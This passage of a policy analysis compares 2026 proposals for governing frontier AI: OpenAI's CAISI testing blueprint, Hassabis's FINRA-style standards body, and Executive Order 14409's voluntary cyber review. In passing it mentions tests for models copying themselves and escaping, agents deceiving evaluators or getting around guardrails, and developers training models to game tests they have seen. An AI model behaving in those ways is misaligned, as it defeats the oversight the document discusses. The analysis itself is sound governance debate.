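Fatima Faisal Khan of the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, marked up the blueprint provision by provision under the same title, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. Khan (2026) concluded that the "mandatory" evaluation is closer to an advisory one. She compared CAISI's role to a well-funded government red team, a group that attacks a system to find its weaknesses, combined with a duty to publish. A developer that disagreed with CAISI could still release the model, and the remaining pressures would be bad publicity at the time and lawsuits if the model caused severe harm.

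Publicity would probably work for most findings, since customers and investors read them too, but less well for the worst ones. A developer has good reason not to publish exactly how its model helps someone make a weapon, and OpenAI would allow companies to redact their safety reports for security, trade secrets and proprietary information. Khan thought those categories broad enough to cover almost anything. The annual auditor would check whether the company had followed its own framework, but that wouldn't establish whether its public report was complete. Khan proposed that companies file an unredacted version with a regulator, whereas Anthropic's framework would give it to the outside evaluator.

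A lawsuit could give CAISI's advice more force, because a company that had ignored a federal warning would have trouble persuading a court that it had been careful. But OpenAI states the principle of liability without the rules needed to apply it. Khan noted that Congress would have to decide what standard of care applied, who could sue, and whether compliance with the framework counted as a defence. Damages also can't reverse a catastrophe, and a large enough one could cost more than any company could pay, so she found the mix of disclosure and liability workable for most risks and weakest for the extreme ones that the blueprint is mainly about.

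OpenAI also proposes enforceable consequences for breaching "transparency, reporting, and safety obligations". It doesn't explain whether a recommendation from CAISI would create such an obligation. If so, a fine for ignoring CAISI would bring the agency close to the approval role that OpenAI rejects. Otherwise, a company could be fined for failing to publish a warning but not for ignoring it.

Mowshowitz expected that if an evaluation produced alarming results, the White House and the security agencies would act whether or not Congress had authorised them to, and the major developers would cooperate. The GPT-5.6 request makes this believable. It also weakens the case for leaving a veto out of the law, because an informal veto has no published grounds, no deadline and no obvious way to challenge it in court.

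The deadline is a further weakness because CAISI's evaluations would constrain developers only to the extent that CAISI could finish them in time. Several developers releasing models in the same month could overwhelm the office, and the models would then be released unexamined when the time limit expired. Khan objected that this reverses the usual logic of precaution, because models are released when the regulator is too busy to test them. She estimated that a House draft of the time implied funding of about $100 million a year. She thought computing power would be a smaller problem than staff, because testing a model costs far less than training one, while the experts who design the tests can earn much more in industry.

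She suggested matching CAISI's budget to the number of evaluations or replacing automatic permission with a limited extension. Gottheimer's American AI Security Act already allows such an extension, though it too ends in automatic permission. Any deadline would also need a rule for when the review period starts. Otherwise, a developer could use up that period by being slow to provide access.

More money and a better deadline could fix the capacity problem, but even a fully staffed CAISI that finished every evaluation on time would have no power to block a release after an alarming result. Khan accepted that keeping a government censor out of release decisions has real value, but she considered the loss of the only binding way to stop a release a drawback for safety.

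### What CAISI and the auditors would have to measure

The blueprint also relies on methods and institutions that don't exist yet. There is no agreed way to measure recursive self-improvement or loss of control, and OpenAI would have CAISI work these out with the developers, using data the developers supply. Khan considered this arrangement the company's most lasting source of influence, because whoever designs the benchmark largely decides what counts as dangerous. She would still include the companies, which hold most of the expertise, but she wanted published methods, independent validation and final authorship by the public body.

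OpenAI's own statements show that the central term, "recursive self-improvement", is unsettled. In June it described AI that speeds up AI development as an early sign of recursive self-improvement in today's systems. In September Lehane wrote that AI agents were already accelerating research, but that this "is not recursive self-improvement" but evidence of where the technology was heading. A reporting duty based on the June description could apply to work companies do now, while one based on the September description might not apply for years.

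The blueprint also does not define "severe risk" or "critical safety incident." As a warning, Khan cited a 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure. Four years after Congress passed it, the government still had no settled definition of a reportable incident.

The more familiar problem with the auditors is that the companies they audit would hire and pay them. Khan proposed the standard remedies of rotation and independent selection, but also questioned whether private auditors are needed. Certified private assessors make sense when the government has too many companies to inspect, but there are only about five frontier developers. Government staff could assess them directly, perhaps sooner than a new profession could form, and without depending on the companies for fees. This seems right for so few developers, though CAISI would then need even more of the experts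 it struggles to hire.

Her most urgent concern was that Congress might displace state laws before the federal rules worked. Congress can do that in a single vote, whereas CAISI would need years to build tests and recruit staff.

### From a licensing agency to testing without a veto

Three years earlier, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had asked for regulators to have much stronger powers. On 16 May 2023 he told a Senate subcommittee that an American or global agency should license the most powerful AI systems and be able to "take that license away", as PBS (2023) reported. A HYGO News clip of the hearing, *Samuel Altman, CEO, OpenAI (ChatGPT) on AI regulations, Senate Hearing*, shows him proposing licensing for "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities". He also wanted safety standards based on testing whether a model could do dangerous things, such as copying itself and escaping.

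Senator Lindsey Graham compared AI to nuclear power, which requires a licence to generate, and asked Altman whether AI tools should need one too. According to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript*, Altman replied that OpenAI had been calling for this. When Graham suggested that an agency should be able to put a company out of business by revoking its licence, Altman said it "clearly" should. Christina Montgomery of IBM, who also testified, did not think a new agency was necessary.

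Altman's prepared remarks were more cautious than these answers. In them, he asked the government to consider "a combination of licensing or registration requirements", according to SiliconANGLE (2023), along with internal and external testing before release. With registration alone, the government only learns that a model exists, so the written version left room for a system in which companies would not need approval. But Altman endorsed licensing several times that day, and a regulator that can revoke a licence can halt a company's work.

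OpenAI then moved away from binding rules. It opposed California's SB 1047 in 2024, and in May 2025 Altman returned to the Senate for a hearing on competition with China, where he stressed that regulation must not leave American AI "slowed down" (Fortune, 2025). Neither position strictly contradicts the 2023 testimony, because someone can favour a federal licence and still oppose a state law or a badly written rule. But Altman's emphasis had shifted from proposing a regulator that could shut down companies to warning senators about the downsides of regulation.

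The June 2026 blueprint revives the 2023 plan's federal body, pre-release tests and outside audits, but not its licensing requirement. It doesn't mention the earlier proposal or explain why a power that Altman once called an obvious part of an agency's job should now be ruled out.

### What changed in September 2026

On 9 September OpenAI published a statement that went beyond the blueprint in some respects. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) wrote that AI-accelerated AI development "demands more than voluntary commitments" and called for mandatory national regulation based on what models can do. He promised that OpenAI would back serious bills even if it would have designed them differently, and he wanted Congress to act before it adjourned. He also endorsed four California bills, including some that OpenAI had earlier declined to support.

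Euronews' *OpenAI makes U-turn and calls for binding national AI safety rules* (2026) treated the statement as a reversal. The statement was a clear change of direction from Altman's 2025 testimony, but a smaller change from the June blueprint, in which OpenAI had already proposed compulsory evaluations, audits and incident reports. Lehane referred readers to the blueprint for the details.

The June text had asked CAISI to supply information about the pace of AI development so that elected governments could decide what to do. In September Lehane went further, writing that governments should establish "shared safety bars for when and how development should slow or stop". He wrote that developers should slow the growth of capabilities if they could not otherwise meet a bar. His proposal would extend public rules from the release of a finished model to the work of making it more capable, which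 the blueprint had left to monitoring.

Lehane did not propose that an agency or court enforce such a bar by ordering a company to stop. Where he described a decision to halt, OpenAI made it under its Preparedness Framework, its internal policy for handling severe risks. He also wanted the leading developers to begin writing common standards at once, with or without the government's help.

Less than a week later, on 15 September, Lehane told lawmakers that OpenAI supported the independent audits in the FRONTIER Act. An outside organisation would have to decide whether a company's safety measures were rigorous enough to keep catastrophic risk at an acceptable level. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reported that the company had not endorsed the whole bill. The bill also contains the Commerce Secretary's emergency halt power, which extends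 to a company's AI development and carries civil or criminal penalties for disobedience, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). OpenAI's support for the audits doesn't show whether it would accept that power.

The Senate's September draft on blocking unsafe models was a more direct test of OpenAI's position. It would have let companies challenge a block in federal court. Lawmakers had made no further progress on it by 28 October, according to Channel NewsAsia's *Anthropic tells California governor courts should be able to block risky AI models*, so OpenAI did not have to take a public side on a finished text.

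On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published the company's next major statement, *People must remain in control of the future*. They argued for limits on how intelligent AI systems become relative to people, because people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if it were far beyond their understanding. The limits could rise as safety techniques and people's own abilities improved. Developers would also have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before crossing each of a series of capability thresholds.

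Altman and Brockman suggested setting the thresholds using perplexity, a measure of how well a language model predicts text, and other evaluations. The condition for passing the first threshold would focus on whether people can still monitor what a model is doing, which has become harder as models have improved. OpenAI began publishing its own perplexity results as a first step. They complained that the company was making costly safety decisions, including its September pause in training, without knowing whether competitors followed comparable standards.

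A rule that nobody may proceed without demonstrating safety resembles the licence Altman proposed in 2023, since the developer has to make its case first. But OpenAI did not say who would judge the demonstration or stop a company that failed it. The rule would be close to Altman's original proposal if a regulator could reject the evidence, but would add little to the promise in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework if each developer judged its own. Neither the September statement nor the November essay endorses a government power to block a model or withdraws the June blueprint's objection to one. Altman called the limits a "high-level idea" whose details would matter a lot, in a post quoted in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

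## Google DeepMind's proposal: an industry-funded standards body

Demis Hassabis's *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* (14 July 2026) proposes that a private organisation, funded mostly by developers, test frontier models before release. Testing would be voluntary at first and later required for entry to the US market, a stricter final requirement than OpenAI's. The organisation would also do work that Anthropic's framework divides between outside evaluators and the government.

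Hassabis is the chief executive of Google DeepMind, but published the paper as a personal manifesto. Later that year, Google itself joined OpenAI and Anthropic in planning such a body.

### How the body would test models

The United States would create the organisation, either as a public-private partnership under federal supervision or as a self-regulatory organisation, which makes and enforces rules for its own members. Hassabis wrote that its board would include independent technical experts and open-source representatives. In his interview for Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), he said they would hold a majority, which his written proposal doesn't specify, and that industry and government would also have seats.

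The body would choose a set of benchmarks, and any model that scored above certain thresholds would count as "Frontier-class". This would measure a model's capabilities directly, instead of using computing and revenue thresholds as the bills do. Less capable models, such as those from most start-ups and universities, would be exempt.

Developers would share a frontier model with the body "up to 30 days before release". This wording sets no minimum, so a company could comply by handing over its model a week before launch. The body would then test for dangerous abilities in cybersecurity, biology and other high-risk fields. It could also test agents, which carry out tasks on their own, for deception and attempts to get around safety guardrails. Federal agencies and the US National Laboratories would help with national security tests.

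At first the body would consult developers when writing its tests. Eventually it would build its own "held-out" tests, which developers can't see in advance and so can't train their models to pass. It would revise the tests perhaps every quarter and retire any that had become too easy. If the dangers grew, it could coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers.

Hassabis gave two main reasons for this design. The body would need a lot of money to hire first-rate experts and buy computing power, and the industry has that money. It would also have to keep up with a field that is advancing faster than anyone's understanding of it. Quarterly revision would avoid the rigid lists that Amodei warned about, though Hassabis didn't compare his plan with legislation.

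The argument about speed is stronger than the one about money. Industry funding doesn't require a private regulator, since drug companies already pay the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) fees to review their products. But a private body could offer salaries above the federal pay scale, which would help with the shortage of experts that is a problem for OpenAI's plan.

In *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, Gadinis (2026) made another argument for independent standard-setting and auditing: the alternative is a regulator controlled by the White House. Hassabis's model would still involve the government, though, because the organisation he wants to copy answers to a federal agency.

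### How FINRA gets its power

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) supervises more than 3,000 American brokerage firms. It is a private non-profit corporation, formed in 2007 by merging an older brokers' association with part of the New York Stock Exchange's regulatory arm. Most of its power comes from the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 and later amendments. The act requires almost every firm that trades securities for the public to belong to a registered securities association. FINRA is the only one open to brokers in general, so a firm that dislikes its rules can't resign and keep trading.

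Members fund FINRA through fees on their revenue, staff and trading. FINRA writes rules for them, inspects their records and punishes violations with fines, suspension or expulsion. In 2021 it ordered the trading app Robinhood to pay about $70 million, partly for giving customers false or misleading information. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, must approve most of FINRA's new rules and can amend existing ones. A firm that FINRA punishes can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC, and finally to a federal court.

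A voluntary AI body could copy the organisation without acquiring these powers, as the table shows.

| Feature | What the law gives FINRA | What a voluntary AI body would have |
|---|---|---|
| Membership | Brokers must join to do business with the public | Developers can refuse to join, or leave |
| Fees | Members must pay to keep trading | Members pay what they have agreed to pay |
| Rules | Binding on members once in force, with SEC approval for most | Binding only by contract |
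| Discipline | Fines, suspension, and expulsion that usually closes the firm | Contractual penalties, and expulsion that leaves the developer free to sell its models |
| Supervision | The SEC can change rules and overturn penalties | None, unless an agency has agreed to a role |

The table omits board independence because it depends less on statute. FINRA's own by-laws give public members more seats than industry members, and an AI body could adopt the same rule.

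Contracts can be effective when the organisation controls something its members need. The New York Stock Exchange was able to discipline its members long before 1934 because a broker it expelled lost access to the trading floor. An AI standards body would have nothing similar to withhold. Hassabis told Axios that being tested would be "a pretty nice, prestige kind of asset", but prestige would do little to keep a company in the scheme if it expected to fail the tests.

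A voluntary body would also lack protection from antitrust law. In *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963), the Supreme Court held that the exchange could be liable under antitrust law for ordering its members to cut off an outside dealer without explanation or a hearing. In *Gordon v. New York Stock Exchange* (1975), the Court shielded the exchange's fixed commissions from antitrust law because Congress had given the SEC power to supervise them. Rival AI companies that agreed through an unsupervised body to slow their work could therefore face an antitrust lawsuit, even if their reason was safety.

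FINRA's record is mixed even though its authority is backed by law. A special committee of its board reported in 2009 that its examiners had missed several chances to investigate Allen Stanford, who was selling fraudulent certificates of deposit through a member firm. The committee also reviewed the case of Bernard Madoff, whose brokerage was a member for decades. He ran his fraud through an investment advisory business, which FINRA had no authority to regulate. An AI body that examined only models due for release would similarly miss models that a company uses internally.

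The difference in membership size also weakens the comparison with FINRA. FINRA has thousands of members, so it loses little income when one leaves. An AI body might have five, and if one large developer left, it could lose a good part of its budget and most of its purpose.

### The constitutional limit on private regulators

Congress could give an AI standards body FINRA's powers, but the Constitution limits how far a private organisation can exercise government authority on its own. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the larger coal producers set wages and hours for the rest. Four years later, in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal v. Adkins*, it upheld a revised law under which producers proposed prices and a federal agency made the final decision.

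The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, applied this principle to FINRA in *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* on 22 November 2024. FINRA had accused Alpine, a Utah brokerage, of violating an order to stop misusing customers' funds and securities, and had begun a fast-track proceeding to expel it. The expulsion would have taken effect before the SEC could review it, and the firm might have gone out of business while waiting. The majority found that Alpine would probably succeed in arguing that this gave FINRA too much unsupervised power. The court barred FINRA from expelling Alpine until the SEC had reviewed the decision or the time to ask for review had run out, but it let the hearing continue. Judge Justin Walker would have stopped the hearing too.

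The ruling was preliminary and did not declare FINRA unconstitutional. The Supreme Court declined to hear Alpine's case in June 2025. Later that month, in *FCC v. Consumers' Research*, it upheld a telephone subsidy scheme in which a private company calculates how much carriers should pay, because the Federal Communications Commission keeps the final decision. The Court then told a lower court to reconsider a ruling against the private authority that regulates American horse racing. The outcomes have depended largely on whether a public agency actually controls the private body.

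Requiring AI models to pass review would raise the same question. If a model failed and the standards body immediately barred it from the market, the developer could argue, as Alpine did, that the harm would occur before any public official had reviewed the decision. A court might answer that delaying one product is much less serious than closing a firm, so *Alpine* doesn't settle the matter. The safest design would have the body recommend and a federal agency decide. But that would give the government a veto, which OpenAI opposed in June and which Hassabis's paper doesn't explicitly propose.

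A purely voluntary body avoids the constitutional problem because it exercises no government power. It also can't keep a model off the market.

### What the other chief executives endorsed

Press reports in July quoted only general statements from the industry, though they described it as united behind Hassabis. Satya Nadella of Microsoft called the paper "an important piece from Demis", according to TechCentral. He described the aim as an ecosystem that encourages innovation and choice "while avoiding any one model drop that breaks the world". In those remarks, he supported preventing a disastrous release but did not say who should prevent it or whether a failed test should block a sale.

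Elon Musk of xAI called the framework "thoughtful" overall and "a good starting point for discussions". This qualified support was warmer than his response in June, when he joked that an AI regulator should be called "AIAIAI". It was also notable because xAI was the only major developer outside the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's existing safety group.

Sam Altman's position is less clear. Peers, in *Hassabis’ AI Standards Idea Gets Support*, listed him among those who praised the proposal, and TechCentral noted that he had called for a similar US-led international forum in the Financial Times earlier that month. Neither report quotes him accepting a compulsory pass. Six weeks earlier, OpenAI's blueprint had ruled out a federal power to block models, so he either supported only the voluntary phase, would accept that power in a private body but not in CAISI, or had changed his mind.

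Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark called the framework "excellent" and said everyone at the frontier now agreed that third parties should test AI systems and use the results to develop standards. He is probably right about the consensus, but it is much narrower than Hassabis's plan.

Microsoft later signed the Paris call for AI safety and security, in which companies and governments promise comparable model evaluations, incident reporting and ways to pause a dangerous system. Diario Huarpe's *OpenAI y Microsoft respaldan un pacto global* notes that the declaration has no sanctions or binding deadlines and names no international authority that could order a suspension. Google and Meta had not signed when the Canadian government joined, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*.

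In September, Musk responded to Amodei's essay calling for slower frontier development with "Dario is right". Hassabis said the essay pointed "towards the right path forward" and linked it to his proposed standards body, according to Yeni Şafak's *Top AI leaders back Amodei’s call to slow frontier development*. Musk's reply doesn't show whether he wants that body, a federal agency or neither to set the pace of development.

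### Control by the companies it regulates

Developers would provide most of the money, hold seats on the board and help write the first tests. The board's independent majority could outvote them but would still need their staff to explain the models and their fees to run the laboratory. TechCentral quoted Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, warning that a process limited to the companies "solves the companies' problems" while letting governments appear to act. He also said that international bodies such as the Basel banking committee had worked because ignoring them carried real penalties.

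Aidan Gomez, who runs Cohere, a smaller Canadian competitor, accused the dominant American companies of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety, according to CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google working to create AI standards body*. He accepted the need for guardrails but objected to letting those companies write them. Hassabis's exemption for weaker models partly addresses this complaint, but it would do little for a company like Cohere if its next model reached the threshold, because its rivals would already have shaped the test.

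Three changes would reduce the companies' control. Congress could set the fees by law, so that no company could threaten to withhold its contribution. A public official could appoint the independent board members. The body could also start with held-out tests instead of introducing them "eventually". The first two changes would need government action.

### Foreign developers and open-weight models

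Hassabis wants the tests to apply to frontier models from any country, open or closed. ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action on AI safety* observed that the only pressure he describes on foreign companies is access to the US market. That could persuade a company with many American customers to comply, but it would matter less to Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Zhipu AI, which can publish a model's weights without selling anything in the United States. China has called for a global AI organisation open to all countries instead of a US-led one.

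Requiring models to pass the test could stop American cloud companies from offering an untested Chinese model, but it couldn't stop people from downloading the weights. Hassabis told Axios that within 18 months open models beyond any government's control could have today's cyber capabilities, along with far graver biological and nuclear ones. His plan could catch an American open-weight model before publication, but it includes no way to stop a foreign one whose developer ignores the test. That would depend on an international agreement, which he hopes the US body would inspire.

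### Failed tests and the end of the voluntary phase

During the voluntary phase, a developer whose model failed could release it anyway. Hassabis doesn't require the body to publish the result, so customers might never learn of the failure. Once review became compulsory, a model that failed would stay out of the US market, but the paper has no procedure for a second test or an appeal. The developer would presumably strengthen its safeguards and try again, without knowing how long the next review would take.

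Because the tests would be updated quarterly, a model could pass in March but be unable to pass the harder version in April. Hassabis wants developers to work with the body on critical vulnerabilities found after release, but he doesn't give it the power to withdraw a model. A pass also wouldn't stop the government from using export controls against a developer, as it did against Anthropic in June.

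The proposal's largest gap is that it doesn't say who decides when testing changes from voluntary to compulsory. Hassabis would make testing compulsory once the test protocol "is shown to be effective and robust", but he names nobody to judge that. If the board decides, companies that prefer voluntary testing can keep asking for more evidence. If the government decides, it will need a legal basis for barring models that fail, most likely an act of Congress. OpenAI's plan likewise doesn't say who decides when CAISI is ready. A law that named the judge and set a date for the decision would settle the question, but Hassabis's argument that his plan is fast depends partly on not waiting for such a law.

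### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Hassabis wanted the body running before the end of 2026. That looked possible in July, when the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* suggested that the industry and the administration might soon agree on a FINRA-style regulator. According to CNA, OpenAI had confirmed by mid-September that it was working on the idea with Anthropic and Google. That week, Senator Bernie Sanders argued for binding international rules instead of "voluntary standards from the industry".

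The plan then lost its federal part. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, relayed a report by The Information that a draft executive order had failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration. The three companies now intended to set up the body without government oversight, at the end of the year or early in 2027. It would write standards for pre-release testing, incident reporting and certifying outside auditors, but its enforcement powers remained undefined.

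The companies were still discussing whether the standards body would test models itself or only write the standards, according to Prothom Alo's *গুগল, ওপেনএআই ও অ্যানথ্রপিকের যৌথ এআই নিরাপত্তা সংস্থা গঠনের উদ্যোগ*, which also drew on The Information. For chief executive, they had approached Arati Prabhakar, a former White House science director, and Sriram Krishnan, the White House's senior AI adviser until June. Krishnan had earlier told the Financial Times that "there will not be an FDA for AI".

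No launch had been announced by early December 2026, so Hassabis's deadline would probably pass without one, or the body launched would be quite unlike the one he described. Without federal supervision, the planned authority would lack what makes FINRA more than a trade association. A body that set standards but ran no tests would omit the core of his proposal.

Other private schemes were under way at the same time. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, welcomed a voluntary document from the White House and several leading developers as a path to self-regulation, but noted that it left other questions of frontier governance unanswered. On 1 December, Traders Magazine's *Long-Term Stock Exchange Files Proposed AI Safety Standards With The SEC* (2026) announced proposed standards that would require annual independent examinations of companies' AI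 safeguards and public reports on them. This plan needs no new statute because an exchange already has legal power to enforce rules that the SEC approves, but it can bind only companies that choose to list on the exchange.

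## The case for voluntary review

The three developers' proposals would all eventually make some outside testing compulsory. The Trump administration wants to keep testing voluntary and use existing law against companies that cause harm. Some of the best-known arguments for this approach come from Mark Zuckerberg and his colleagues at Meta, from Jensen Huang, who runs the chip company Nvidia, and from advocates of open-weight models. Meta and Nvidia both joined the White House accord in September, so they have at least promised to accept outside audits.

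### Writing rules too early

In October 2023 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that regulating leading AI models at that point would be like regulating jet airliners in 1925, before anyone had invented them. Legislators in 1925 would have had to guess how jets fail. AI tests also go out of date quickly, so Hassabis wants to revise his every quarter. If Congress wrote today's tests into a statute, developers might have to keep passing them long after researchers had found better ones. Under a voluntary system, companies and evaluators could first find out which checks catch real problems, and Congress could then write those into law. The accord's signatories took this view, writing that eventually "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

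Amodei gave much the same reason for his caution in 2023 and 2024, so he and the administration disagree partly about timing. He has a good case for acting now on cyberattacks, because Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of serious vulnerabilities. The case for waiting is stronger on loss of control, since there is no agreed way to measure it yet.

The history of aviation also suggests that a law can be binding without fixing the technical details. Congress passed the Air Commerce Act in 1926, a year after the date in LeCun's hypothetical. The Commerce Department then licensed pilots, certified aircraft and wrote the technical standards, which it could revise without a new statute. An AI law could require a review and leave the tests to an agency. The agency might still choose bad tests, but it could replace them faster than Congress could.

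Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, whom Trump chose in October to lead his AI effort, uses the aviation comparison to argue for a light approach. Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'* quotes him as saying that the country "promoted both aviation and safety at the same time", and that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which he once chaired, did the same for investment and investor protection. These are odd precedents for voluntary review, because a new type of airliner needs a certificate before it can carry passengers, and a company must register most public share offerings with the SEC before selling them.

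### The advantage of large companies

LeCun also accused the leading AI companies of seeking "regulatory capture under the guise of AI safety". Compliance costs don't shrink for smaller companies. A $5 million audit would hardly matter to a developer with billions in revenue, but it would take a quarter of a start-up's $20 million budget. Large companies can also afford lawyers and lobbyists to help shape the rules.

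Huang made a more personal version of this complaint in Paris in June 2025, saying Amodei thought AI was so frightening that only Anthropic should build it. Anthropic replied that Amodei had never claimed this. Huang has a commercial interest in the question because Nvidia sells chips to AI developers and gains when there are more of those developers. Meta has a different interest, as one of the large companies the new rules would probably cover.

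The cost argument is weak against laws that exempt small companies. Anthropic's framework would cover only developers that pass both a computing threshold and a financial one, and the AI Kill Switch Act has a similar pair of tests. A start-up with a $20 million budget would be exempt from both. The argument is stronger against Hassabis's plan, which would use benchmark scores alone, so a small company with an unusually capable model would have to submit it. But exempting small companies leaves a gap in safety, as Governor Newsom complained when he vetoed SB 1047, and the gap will widen if dangerous models become cheaper to train.

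Voluntary arrangements can favour large companies too. Under the accord, six companies will meet regularly to set standards, and they have declared that every company training and deploying frontier models should adopt the same controls. Arnold & Porter warned that courts, insurers and customers might come to treat such standards as the normal level of care, even for companies that had no part in writing them. A start-up could then face much the same costs as under a statute, but without the public hearings or the exemption.

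### Open-weight models and release tests

Some rules that work for closed models don't work for open-weight ones, because anyone who has the weights can retrain the model to remove its safeguards. A realistic release test would have to assume that some users will do so. A model that passes when offered as a chatbot behind its developer's filters might therefore fail when offered for download. If passing were mandatory, developers who publish their weights could in effect be barred from releasing their most capable models.

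In his essay *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward* (2024), Zuckerberg argued that open models should be safer because many more people can inspect them. He also doubted that closed development would keep American models from China, since a capable spy agency could steal the weights, and thought the United States could lose its lead by keeping models closed. In 2023 Mozilla, the non-profit behind Firefox, organised a joint statement that also argued that public access and scrutiny make technology safer. Huang told his Paris audience that developers who want to be safe should work in the open and not "in a dark room".

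The Trump administration adopted this position in its AI Action Plan of July 2025, which promised support for open models and called the choice between open and closed release "fundamentally up to the developer".

The argument from scrutiny works better for ordinary software than for dangerous models. When someone finds a flaw in an open-source web server, the people who run it have good reason to install the fix. But someone who wants a model's help with a pathogen will keep the version that provides it. Inspection after publication can warn the public about such a model, but it can't remove the copies people have already downloaded.

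A release test is also possible for open-weight models, because the developer controls the weights until it publishes them. The real objection is that more of these models would fail. For most of them, the benefits to researchers and small companies probably outweigh the danger, and a capability threshold would exempt them. Nobody can undo publication, which is a reason to test the few that could help cause mass casualties before release. Zuckerberg wrote in July 2025 that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source" as it worked towards superintelligence. He therefore accepts that someone should decide whether publication is safe, but wants the developer to make that decision.

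### Competition with China

Trump's main objection to regulation is that a slowdown could give Chinese companies the advantage. Clayton thinks being first is also safer, and told the Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high" (Khaleej Times, *Trump names national intelligence chief*, 2026). He argued that falling behind would increase the dangers from adversaries, and that a country in the lead could deal with them better. If a Chinese developer reached a dangerous capability first, American officials would have no chance to examine the model or prepare defences before others could use it.

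Huang, who advises Trump on AI, has made a narrower argument. In December 2025, the month Trump signed an order against state AI laws, Huang said that state-by-state regulation would bring the industry to a halt and endanger national security, but he called federal regulation the wisest course. He objects to a patchwork of rules, which a single national testing requirement could avoid.

How much a review helps China depends on how long it takes. During a 30-day review, a developer can keep training its next model and using the current one internally. It loses a month of sales, and American businesses get the product a month later. An open-ended review could do far more damage, which is a good reason to set a deadline. Chinese developers also face restrictions. Since August 2023, China has required a security assessment before some generative AI services open to the public, with political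 content among the main concerns.

Competition with China is also a reason for some kinds of oversight. A stolen or published American model reaches Chinese developers whether or not it was reviewed, so protecting weights and checking open releases may do more to preserve the American lead than launching a month earlier.

### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. He had been due to sign a stricter version in late May. That draft, which Politico published on 22 May, would have asked developers for 90 days of government access. Trump delayed the signing after objections from industry and from David Sacks, his former AI adviser, according to Craig McDonogh, a consultant quoted in PPC Land (2026). The signed order cut the period to 30 days. For a developer that finishes a new model every three months, a 90-day review would have ended just as the next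 model was ready.

The text of the order, in the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), deals almost entirely with cybersecurity. Trump gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, 60 days to design a process with the following steps:

1. The agencies develop a classified benchmark that measures how well AI models can carry out advanced cyber operations. The director of the NSA, after consulting other officials, determines the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".
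2. A developer may ask the government whether a model it is working on qualifies.
3. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". The government must protect the developer's confidential information and intellectual property.
4. The developer and the government together choose the trusted partners who will get early access.

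The order counts the 30 days from the release to trusted partners, so the public might wait much longer. Tom's Hardware described the 30 days as coming before any wider release, and Breaking Defense (2026) described them as coming before publication. The sequence is meant to give defenders a head start, so that banks and utilities can use a powerful model to find and repair their weak points before criminals can use it. Trump also ordered a Treasury-led clearinghouse to coordinate the search for vulnerabilities and the distribution of patches.

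Voluntary review makes the most sense for helping defenders, because developers and the government both want models to be useful to them. Their interests may diverge if test results give reason to delay a profitable product. The order sets no pass mark and doesn't require developers to fix problems or publish the government's findings. It also has no benchmark for biological weapons or loss of control, so a model that is dangerous only in those ways would not qualify for review.

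Section 3 also contains a disclaimer that nothing in the section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing, publishing, releasing or distributing AI models. The disclaimer applies only to that section, and another clause preserves every power agencies already have by law. The Commerce Department used such a power later in June, when it put Claude Fable 5 under export controls.

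White House spokeswoman Liz Huston called the order a "common-sense approach of collaborating with industry", according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each described it as an important step. OpenAI was already asking Congress for compulsory testing, so the companies' approval doesn't show that they thought the order was enough.

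The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out several gaps in the order. Major developers might decline to take part, the criteria might be too narrow, and 30 days might be too short to identify the risks. The order doesn't define a covered frontier model and relies on money that Congress has already appropriated. The report also warns that collecting sensitive details about AI models in federal systems could make those systems a target.

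### Can a voluntary scheme work as an unwritten licence?

Dean Ball feared that the order's classified process could become a permit system in practice. If the NSA tells a developer that its new model is covered, the developer may not know how close the model was to the threshold or whether the NSA would treat a competitor's model the same way, because the benchmark is classified. The developer can lawfully refuse access, but the same government buys AI products and controls exports, and the developer can't tell what consequences a refusal would have. Most companies would probably cooperate, and if officials then asked for a delay, most would probably agree to that too.

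The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) also noted that, despite the word "voluntary", the order builds "significant institutional architecture" around the NSA's benchmarks. Breaking Defense went further, claiming that developers can't opt out of NSA oversight. That is true of models the NSA can already access, for instance through a public API. But to test an unreleased model, the NSA would need the developer to hand it over, which the order doesn't require.

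The government has good reason to classify the tests. A detailed list of the hacking tasks a model can perform would help attackers, and developers could train their models to do well or badly on tests they had seen. But the government could keep the test questions secret and still publish a general description of the threshold, the number of models reviewed and the time each review took. It could also create a way to appeal. The order does none of this, and it states that it creates no rights enforceable in court.

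The administration's actions support Ball's concern more than the text of the order does. Within weeks of promising not to create a licence, the administration asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6. That request weakens the usual claim that voluntary review protects companies from government overreach.

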